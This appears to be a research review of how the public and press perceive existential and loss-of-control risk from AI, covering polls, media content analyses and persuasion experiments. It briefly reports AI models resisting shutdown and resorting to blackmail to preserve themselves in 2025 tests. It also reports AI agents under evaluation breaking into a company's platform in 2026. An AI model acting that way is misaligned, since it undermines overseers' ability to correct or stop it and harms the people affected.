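A survey already under way when the news broke would give better evidence, because researchers could compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after, when little else had time to change. Rutgers' summer wave, with 5,154 respondents over four weeks, might allow this comparison for the break-in. It would be of little use for the letter, which appeared only four days before fieldwork ended. People who answer promptly can also differ from those who answer late, so researchers would have to check that the two groups were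 otherwise alike.

Annenberg's summer survey reduces that problem because it came in two batches, one of 652 people between 16 and 28 June and one of 668 between 7 and 19 July. But the margin of error is about 5 points for each batch and about 7 for a comparison between them, so only a large shift in opinion would stand out. Asking respondents whether they had heard of the break-in would help too, though people who follow such news may have been more worried to begin with.

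### Had warnings failed to raise concern about existential risk?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern about widespread existential risks", despite three years of prominent warnings. They relied on polls and online search data.

Their main polling evidence is that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The surveys they cite include a 2023 British government survey and their own 2025 survey in five countries. Two polls of different populations can give the same figure even if concern has risen or fallen in each population.

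YouGov's repeated question is a better test, and its results support them for the first part of the period. Concern about the end of the human race was ten points lower in late 2024 than in April 2023, even though the one-sentence statement was published between the two polls. If the statement raised concern, the effect had since worn off or been outweighed. Concern about harm, as measured by Gallup, also fell over roughly the same years.

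The claim was already doubtful when it appeared, because YouGov had found an increase since March 2025. The 2026 figures weaken it further, because liberals had become much more worried about extinction than they were in 2023. Conservatives were about as worried as before.

This still does not prove that the warnings worked. Liberals and conservatives could hear the same scientists and company directors, yet only liberals became more concerned. Warnings may persuade only people inclined to believe them, or liberals may have turned against AI for political reasons and then become more willing to believe the worst about it. The polls cannot show which explanation is right.

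The search data are harder to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until press coverage of chatbot-linked suicides in late August 2025.

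People search for what they want to know about, which isn't necessarily what they worry about. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while searches for "AI regulation" were still near zero. Since search volume did not reflect such a widely held view, it could also fail to reflect widespread fear of extinction.

Search results also depend on which terms are tracked, since someone frightened by a news story might search for "AI takeover", the name of the company involved, or the title of a book. Indices such as Google Trends show interest relative to the busiest moment in the comparison, so a single burst of searches can make everything else look flat, and a value near zero doesn't mean that nobody was searching.

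The search data are more informative about sudden changes. Searches for the phrase did not jump after the 2023 statement, even briefly, as they should have if the statement had made many people curious about extinction, although searches for regulation did rise when the news was about teenagers and chatbots. This supports the narrower claim that expert warnings did not prompt many people to look into the danger for themselves. The series ends in 2025, so it cannot show whether the break-in at Hugging Face prompted them to do so.

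Trippenbach and colleagues also argued that warnings had not led the public to demand political action, and this claim was better supported. When The Argument polled voters in early June 2026, only 6% placed AI among their top two issues, even though liberals' fear of extinction had probably been growing for more than a year. The poll ended about a month before the break-in, and only asking the same question again could show whether AI has since become a higher priority.

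## How the press has reported AI that resists shutdown

Few people read technical reports on AI, so most of those who know that AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests probably learned it from the news. Up to late 2024, the press wrote far less about AI escaping human control than about misuse, discrimination and AI's effects on the economy. The stories about loss of control could still be memorable, because some journalists described software in words usually used for people, such as "unhinged".

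### How researchers count what the press prints

In a content analysis, researchers systematically count what texts contain. They pick outlets and dates, search a database for keywords, discard irrelevant articles and sort the rest, often by frame. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects over others. If an AI system ignores a stop command at a power station, one journalist might frame the event as a machine escaping control and another as a company cutting corners.

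For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker searched eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it also matched authors' initials, so they will have missed articles that never spelled the term out. Of the 2,594 articles they found, they kept the 1,588 that took some view of AI rather than only mentioning it.

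Eleven trained coders then recorded every frame in each article. To check that they agreed, Zai and colleagues had them code a shared set of 110 articles and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the version they used, chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. With ten categories, coders who agreed 73% of the time would score (0.73 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.70, the score these coders reached for frames. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

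One frame in this study covered both AI as a "creepy" technology and AI that overrules or wipes out humanity, so its share of coverage can't show how often newspapers wrote about loss of control. Good agreement between coders shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but the categories may still be too broad for a particular purpose.

Software can code far more articles than people can, but less reliably. When Zai and colleagues analysed the same newspapers both ways, human coders attributed 63% of the frames to journalists and 3% to politicians. The software put journalists at 15% of the voices and politicians at 33%, largely because it counted people an article named even if they weren't interpreting AI. Human coders also rated the tone of articles about AI and progress as mostly favourable, while the software rated it as mostly unfavourable.

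Content analysis can show what outlets printed but cannot show what readers came to believe, because a reader may skip an article, distrust it or forget it. *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, a Dutch study, links an analysis of news about ChatGPT to repeated surveys of the same people, so researchers can check whether people who saw more of the coverage changed their views.

### From UK headlines to counts across 27 countries

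Fear of losing control of AI appeared in newspapers well before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found that concern about losing control grew, as did hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 UK headlines about AI from between 1 January and 30 May 2023 for *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, the best-known study of press coverage of AI in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 to 195 over that period. The largest group, 37%, warned of "impending danger". Another 26% explained the technology, 13% described useful things it could do, and 11% described errors or harmful uses.

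The 37% covers more than warnings about loss of control. The category includes a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", but also "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", which is about employment. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and the articles themselves may have been calmer. The collection ended on the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, so it missed nearly all the coverage of that statement.

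A year earlier, the same fears had been rare in leading American newspapers. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared.

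Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the release. Articles focused increasingly on experts and political leaders, and they associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. Those dangers presumably included job loss, so the finding is about alarm over AI in general.

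*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found that articles about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, increased more than articles about long-term risks. In one article about long-term risks, the writer accused leading AI companies of playing "Russian roulette". Most articles in the study made no central argument about risk.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest count so far. It covers English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, of which 16,312 reported some harm or risk from AI. Existential risk, a category that includes loss of control, appeared in 7% of these, and economic risks appeared in 25%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, applies different categories to articles from six countries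 over the same period. The two samples overlap, so neither study independently confirms the other.

| Study and corpus | Jobs and the economy | Other immediate harms | Existential risk or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues: 208 US articles, 2021–22 | Mass job loss 2% | Bias and inequality 25%, surveillance and privacy 20% | Threat to humanity in "a few articles" |
| Roe and Perkins: 671 UK headlines, 2023 | Part of "impending danger" (37%) | Errors and harmful uses 11% | Part of "impending danger" (37%) |
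| Allaham and colleagues: 16,312 articles, 27 countries, 2022–24 | 25% | Privacy 14%, discrimination 13% | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues: 7,983 US articles, 2022–24 | 37%, including the environment | Misuse 31%, discrimination 20%, misinformation 20% | Part of "system safety" (20%) |

Only the 27-country study gives separate figures for the economy and existential risk in a large set of articles. About one in 14 of its articles on AI's harms raised existential risk. Of all 42,853 AI articles the researchers started with, including those that reported no harm, about 1,180, or 3%, raised it.

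The "system safety" category in the American figures is too broad to show much about coverage of AI that resists shutdown. It includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also AI that is unreliable or hard to understand, so a story about a chatbot that makes arithmetic mistakes would be counted with one about a system that evades shutdown. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, falls under a different category that also covers over-reliance on AI. That category appeared in only 9% of the American articles.

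The 7% is also approximate because a language model did most of the sorting. Two of the researchers first labelled 1,060 reported harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly. The model's labels matched theirs much less well, so the researchers reported only the six broad categories in which it found at least 70% of the harms that belonged there. In some of these, only about 65% of its labels were right. At those rates, for every 100 real mentions of existential risk, the model would find 70 and wrongly add 38. The total of 108 would be about right, but about a third of the articles in it would be mislabelled.

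Paywalls also limited the study, because the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified. The counts don't reflect prominence, so a passing remark about extinction counts as much as a long front-page story, although readers are more likely to remember the front-page story.

The press covers economic risks from AI more than existential ones, and the public seems to worry about them more. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, economic risks appeared in about three and a half times as many articles as existential risks. When Anthropic later surveyed Americans, more than twice as many worried about job loss as about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. News coverage may have shaped people's worries, or journalists may have written about what already worried their readers. Journalists and the public could also have been reacting to the same events.

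The idea that people fear what their newspapers print fits political differences less well. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets raised existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. In American articles about system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable software and weak safeguards. Yet YouGov found that fear of extinction grew among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. Much of the rise among liberals probably came after the period these article collections cover, so coverage may have shifted too. But the earlier pattern gave no reason to expect that liberals would become the more frightened group.

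More recent studies of leading newspapers also find that coverage emphasizes society and the economy. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed social and economic effects most. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023, in which journalists often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. That is a different fear of losing control, because a society may feel unable to refuse a technology even when its operators can switch off every system.

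### The shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that AI models had resisted shutdown in tests. Anthropic reported that models had resorted to blackmail in tests. Both large corpora end in October 2024, so they contain no coverage of these reports.

Before these reports, headlines about dangerous AI mostly relied on somebody's prediction or on something odd a chatbot had written. The examples below come from Roe and Perkins and from a Columbia Journalism Review article on coverage of ChatGPT. The fourth is part of a longer headline.

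| Headline from 2023 | Danger | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive'" | A machine with desires | The chatbot's own output |
| "Microsoft's new ChatGPT AI starts sending 'unhinged' messages to people" | Erratic behaviour | The chatbot's own output |
| "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'" | Extinction | A businessman's warning |
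| "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it" | Extinction and loss of control | A scientist's warning |
| "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss" | Unspecified | A company director's warning |
| "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" | Job loss | A forecast |

None of the six headlines describes a test. The Bing headline comes closest to describing self-preservation, but a chatbot can produce the sentence "I want to be alive" without doing anything to stay on. The quotation marks show that the words came from the chatbot, but the headline doesn't mention that such systems can write convincingly in almost any role. The job headline is about managers replacing workers, but "Rise of the bots!" makes it sound like a revolt.

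A test shows what a system did, so it is stronger evidence than a prediction or a line of chatbot text. It is also easier to misreport, because researchers set up the situation and the behaviour may appear in only some attempts. To judge the result, readers need to know both facts, and they need a description that goes no further about the system's motives than what the researchers measured.

Hou and colleagues ran an experiment comparing human-like and neutral descriptions of AI. They tested for human-like language by asking whether the verb is strongly associated with human activity and whether the sentence presents the AI as performing the action. They counted a phrase as neutral only if both answers were no. The sentences below apply these tests to an imaginary experiment in which a model stayed on in 7 of 100 attempts to shut it down.

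| Possible headline | Human-type verb? | AI as the actor? | Mentions a test? | Gives a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI refuses to be switched off | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI refused to be switched off in 7 of 100 tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system keeps running after shutdown command | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown command fails in 7 of 100 tests of AI system | No | No | Yes | Yes |

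Neutral wording does not always make a headline more accurate. The first headline could lead readers to think that the model always disobeys and that this happened in ordinary use. The third uses a more neutral verb but is equally misleading on both points. The second uses "refused" but gives readers more of the information they need than the third does. The fourth is neutral and precise, but it sounds as if it describes a broken switch. If the model had rewritten the shutdown program, that headline would omit the most important fact.

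Blackmail is harder to describe neutrally, because the word names something a person does on purpose. One of the texts in Hou and colleagues' experiment covered blackmail by Claude, and one comprehension question was "What did Claude threaten to do in its blackmail message?" The question uses a human-type verb, "threaten," with Claude as the actor. A journalist could write that the model generated a message containing a threat, but most readers would probably still picture a blackmailer.

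Human-like wording can also hide the people involved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" obscure the decisions of those who design, buy and run a system, and spread responsibility so widely that nobody is clearly responsible. Stories about tests are most likely to leave out the researchers who designed the scenario, and stories about real incidents the developers and operators who could have prevented them.

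It is less clear how common such wording is in the news. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), citing earlier research, describes recent media coverage as "replete with assertions of sentience". *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* uses a more exact method. Researchers picked out 2,188 sentences in which a language model is the grammatical subject, and coders marked separately whether each sentence presented the model as acting and whether it used words for mental states. The same method could show how often journalists covering the 2025 tests wrote that a model "wanted" to survive and how often they wrote only that it stayed on.

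### Misleading coverage or useful warning

Some critics think the problem begins with the researchers' own language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and argues that the findings often don't justify describing models as having beliefs and desires. One example is the paper *Language models often know when they are being evaluated*. In that study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance, which shows that they can tell two kinds of text apart, but the title suggests something closer to a person noticing that they are being watched.

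The same critique quotes researchers who wrote in other papers that models "understand that they are scheming" or are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". It objects that a model has no single identity that could hold such intentions, because a prompt can make it play many roles. A journalist who writes that an AI system "wanted" to survive may therefore be repeating the researchers accurately. Comparing the article with the original report would then reveal no distortion, although both might overstate what happened.

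Other critics object to how much attention speculative dangers receive. In a 2022 article that Vicsek and colleagues quote, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged journalists to hold powerful companies to account instead of "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems". The journal Nature made a similar case in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

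Nature's editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," and gave two main reasons. They compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from real problems. They also argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing one heart attack is much worse than a wasted examination.

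Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned managers six months earlier that rubber seals could fail, and the night before the launch they argued against it. NASA officials reacted with open disdain, and the managers overruled the engineers. Price concludes that people should listen to experts who bring unwelcome news and be suspicious of their own wish to dismiss them.

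The acceptable level of risk for AI would have to be far lower than for a shuttle, because eight billion lives could be at stake instead of seven. As a crude upper limit, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Even a risk that small, applied to all of humanity, would amount to 800 expected deaths (8 billion divided by 10 million). Those who want to set the danger aside therefore need to be almost certain that they are right, while those who want to investigate it need only show that it is credible.

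An obvious objection is that anyone could then block any project by alleging a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but denies that it applies here, because leading AI scientists consider the danger serious and the probabilities they give are not tiny. The argument therefore depends on expert opinion, and Price acknowledges that major figures in the field disagree.

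Price wrote before the 2025 tests, but the same reasoning supports publicising them. A test in an artificial setting can reveal a fault before it causes harm, just as the engineers warned about the seals before the launch. On this view, it would be a mistake to withhold such a result for fear of frightening people. The case for publicising results became stronger in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into a real company's platform.

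Nature's editors and Price partly address different questions. Price shows that present harms don't justify ignoring a larger future one, and recommends that the same community work on both. This doesn't refute the claim that talk of doomsday benefits technology companies, since a warning can be correct and also good for business. An editor could accept Price's recommendation and report every shutdown test promptly while still banning the word "wanted", because the recommendation doesn't settle which words a newspaper should use or how much space it should give each danger.

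Allaham and colleagues' count gives little support to the claim that existential risk distracts the press from present harms, because existential risk took up a small share of coverage from 2022 to 2024. That average could hide a burst of attention in mid-2023, when *Nature*'s editors were writing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines and found no consistent sign of distraction.

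Even limited coverage can matter if it reaches people in power. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of the assumptions behind existential risk from AI, notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Journalists could then report a political leader's words as well as the scientists'.

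### Fiction as a source of frames

Many researchers think that journalists' ideas about rogue AI come partly from novels and films. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 about stories about AI. The scholars described two kinds of negative story, one in which AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over, and another in which it threatens a person's livelihood or safety. They agreed that coverage swings unhelpfully between presenting AI as a threat and as a salvation, and they nearly always blamed the media, science-fiction writers or big technology companies.

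They also thought that more modest stories lose out because they attract less attention and advertising revenue. An article about a system that helps to heat a house efficiently is duller than one about a system that won't turn off. These are informed opinions about coverage, and Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the 27-country count, complained in 2023 of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Only 7% of the articles in that count raised existential risk. Two things could explain the apparent conflict. "Rise of the bots!" shows that fiction can affect the way journalists write about subjects other than existential risk, which a count of topics would miss. The complaint also dates from the first months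 after ChatGPT's release, when coverage may have been more dramatic than it was later.

Horvathova, in a dissertation at the London School of Economics, looked for overlaps with science fiction in UK articles about existential risk from AI. This kind of close reading can show that a journalist and a screenwriter tell similar stories, but not that one borrowed from the other, since both may be drawing on the same older material. Counting the articles about shutdown tests that mention *The Terminator* or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would at least show how often the borrowing is explicit.

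The frames are older than modern AI. Zai and colleagues list several that researchers have found in coverage of various technologies, including Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and the runaway train. They note that such descriptions often come from mythology or religion. In each of these stories, people start something they cannot stop. Journalists would have had a familiar way to explain an AI system that stays on after a shutdown command even without films about robots.

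## Experiments on how headlines, arguments and messages change opinion

Experiments can test whether reading something changes people's minds, which counting news stories or surveying readers does not show. Researchers decide at random who reads what. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so a later difference in their answers probably comes from what they read.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative online survey in the United States to test how media framing affects support for AI. Some people read a text that framed AI as social progress, and others read one that framed it as a Pandora's box. The texts appeared either without pictures or with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. People who read the progress text supported AI more. The pictures had no effect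 by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. The study measured support for AI rather than fear of losing control of it, which later experiments come closer to measuring.

### The distraction hypothesis

Critics such as Nature's editors have argued that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers preregistered all three studies, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

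Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how sensational the writing was. This made the groups easier to compare, but the setup was less realistic than ordinary news reading because few people read five stories in a row about existential risks.

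Participants then rated various outcomes. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers call capability. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it occurred. In Study 3, they used all three measures. The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

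| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Immediate risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
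| Impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The effect in Study 3 was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. This is modest, but people had read only five headlines. The evidence was weaker on the ten-point scale.

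The same headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimated effects on this concern are positive, and in Study 1 people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as clearly more capable of causing immediate harm. Alarming news may make people warier of AI in general.

In all four groups of Study 3, people rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood. They rated both kinds of risk about equally for impact, which is odd if taken literally, since human extinction would have a greater impact than biased software. Some participants may have found it hard to imagine the impact of something they did not expect to happen.

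### A near miss and the problem of many tests

Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 supports the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant, so they accept a false alarm in one out of 20 tests where there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in Study 2. If none were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Across the 69 hypotheses in all three studies, it would be about 97%.

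Researchers therefore adjust p-values upwards when they run many tests. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest method, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi must have used a less strict method, because their adjustment raised a value of 0.45 only to 0.67. Even so, it raised the p-value for the fall in Study 2 from below 0.005 to 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

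The result does not prove that the fall was a fluke, because a p-value of 0.049 would have been only slightly stronger evidence. Study 3 repeated the measurement and found a rise of 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from its p-value. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one remains possible. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the results may also differ because Britons reacted differently.

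The critics' complaint was partly about attention, which ratings do not capture well. A member of parliament could rate extinction and biased software as equally serious and still spend their limited time on a hearing about extinction. The experiments show that readers did not consistently become less concerned about present harms, but do not show how legislatures, newspapers or research funders divide their time and money.

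### One argument at a time

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven short texts and then asked again. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. In that round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which is small next to the average estimate of 24%.

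In the first, much smaller round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Each argument in that round came with a list of counterarguments. When AI Impacts removed the lists, estimates rose overall. Experiments that present a warning without counterarguments may therefore overstate how persuasive it would be in a public debate, where opponents would respond.

How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor measure of whether it has persuaded them. One of the eleven texts was a dummy with the same introduction as the others, about how advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a real argument four out of five for compellingness but lowered their own risk estimate from 26% to 0%.

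Asking people whether they have changed their minds has a similar weakness, because somebody who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on an online forum, describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. In the main round of AI Impacts' poll, which compared people's answers before and after, only a fifth gave a higher answer afterwards.

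The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as the speed of change or the spread of catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including AI as a second intelligent species, raised estimates less. This ranking is uncertain because at most about 45 people read each text. If it holds up, it suggests that people find society mismanaging AI more believable than AI turning against its makers.

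### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied gave people much more material to consider. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then led a 35-minute conversation, raising objections such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

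Among the 89 people with matching questionnaires, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a few people crossing a boundary can shift a median by a whole band. Most people did not change their estimates, and newcomers to the subject changed theirs the most.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
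|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person with none | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. The newcomers may have had more to learn or may not yet have heard the objections. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

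Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event itself. People answered the second questionnaire right after the talk, with the speaker still in the room, and some may have felt pressure to agree even though the poll was anonymous. Soares also had a stake in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study and was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of this danger. A fairer comparison would assign seats by lottery and also survey the people who did not get one.

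The audience was also unusual in that its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, about twice the figure in the AI Impacts polls. Part of that gap may come from the Harvard question's assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and much of the rest may come from the audience having chosen to attend. The study shows that some of these people could become even more worried, but not how the talk would affect people who would not have chosen to attend.

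### Stories of blackmail and escape

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues had 97 Americans read seven or eight pages of warnings about AI. The excerpts came from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on tests in which models used blackmail to preserve themselves.

Readers' views of AI's effect on society became less favorable by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how probable the data were if opinion had changed and if it had not. The data were about 37 times more probable with a change than without one for confidence in testing, and about 147,000 times more probable for views of AI's effect on society. Fear of catastrophe did not increase fear about jobs, since expectations about AI replacing human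 workers stayed much the same.

Agreement with statements about loss of control fell slightly after people read the frightening packet, from 3.21 to 3.07. It would probably have fallen whatever they had read, because the statements they judged afterwards were stronger. The earlier statements were mild, for instance that AI can influence opinions and that people may rely on it too much. The later ones included the claim that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI.

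Comparing groups avoids this problem, because everyone saw the same two sets of statements. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among those who read the warnings, by about 0.35 among readers of neutral articles on language models, and by about 0.72 among readers of neutral articles on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. If answers varied about equally within each group, the gap between the warnings and the articles on recommendation systems is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the warnings and the articles on language models is only just large enough to rule chance out.

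The warnings therefore probably made people more fearful of losing control of AI. The articles on language models are an imperfect comparison because they also told readers that nobody fully understands how such models work, which may have been unsettling in itself. Participants read all three warnings together, so researchers can't tell from the result how much the blackmail story contributed. They could test this by omitting that story for half the readers.

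Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people reacted to a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The script for the first round, in late July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it did not make catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in.

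Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real, and many participants were horrified. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before, which may help explain why national polls moved so little after it.

These focus groups had no control group, and the break-in was not the only change to the script. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, and openly admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that such films make loss of control seem fictional. In these groups, people compared the films with a real event, which may have helped them understand the event.

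### Who gives the warning

The warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to the liberals in Engagious' first round of focus groups but not to the conservatives. This is only loosely consistent with YouGov's finding that liberals have become more afraid of extinction since 2023 while conservatives have not, because the focus groups were small and the poll did not measure what caused the fear.

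Appeals to expert opinion also did badly in the AI Impacts polls, raising estimates less than any other argument. Respondents may distrust experts, but a reader of the results proposed another explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so someone who had just answered 20% might reasonably lower their estimate.

According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than they view climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. This doesn't necessarily make AI scientists less persuasive when they warn of danger. People who think a field produces unintended consequences already accept part of the warning, and may find it more credible from someone who works in that field.

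Political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. The conservatives in the focus groups may therefore have been reacting to three particular company directors more than to AI researchers as a group. To test this, researchers would have to show everyone the same paragraph and change only the name at the bottom.

### How long the effects last

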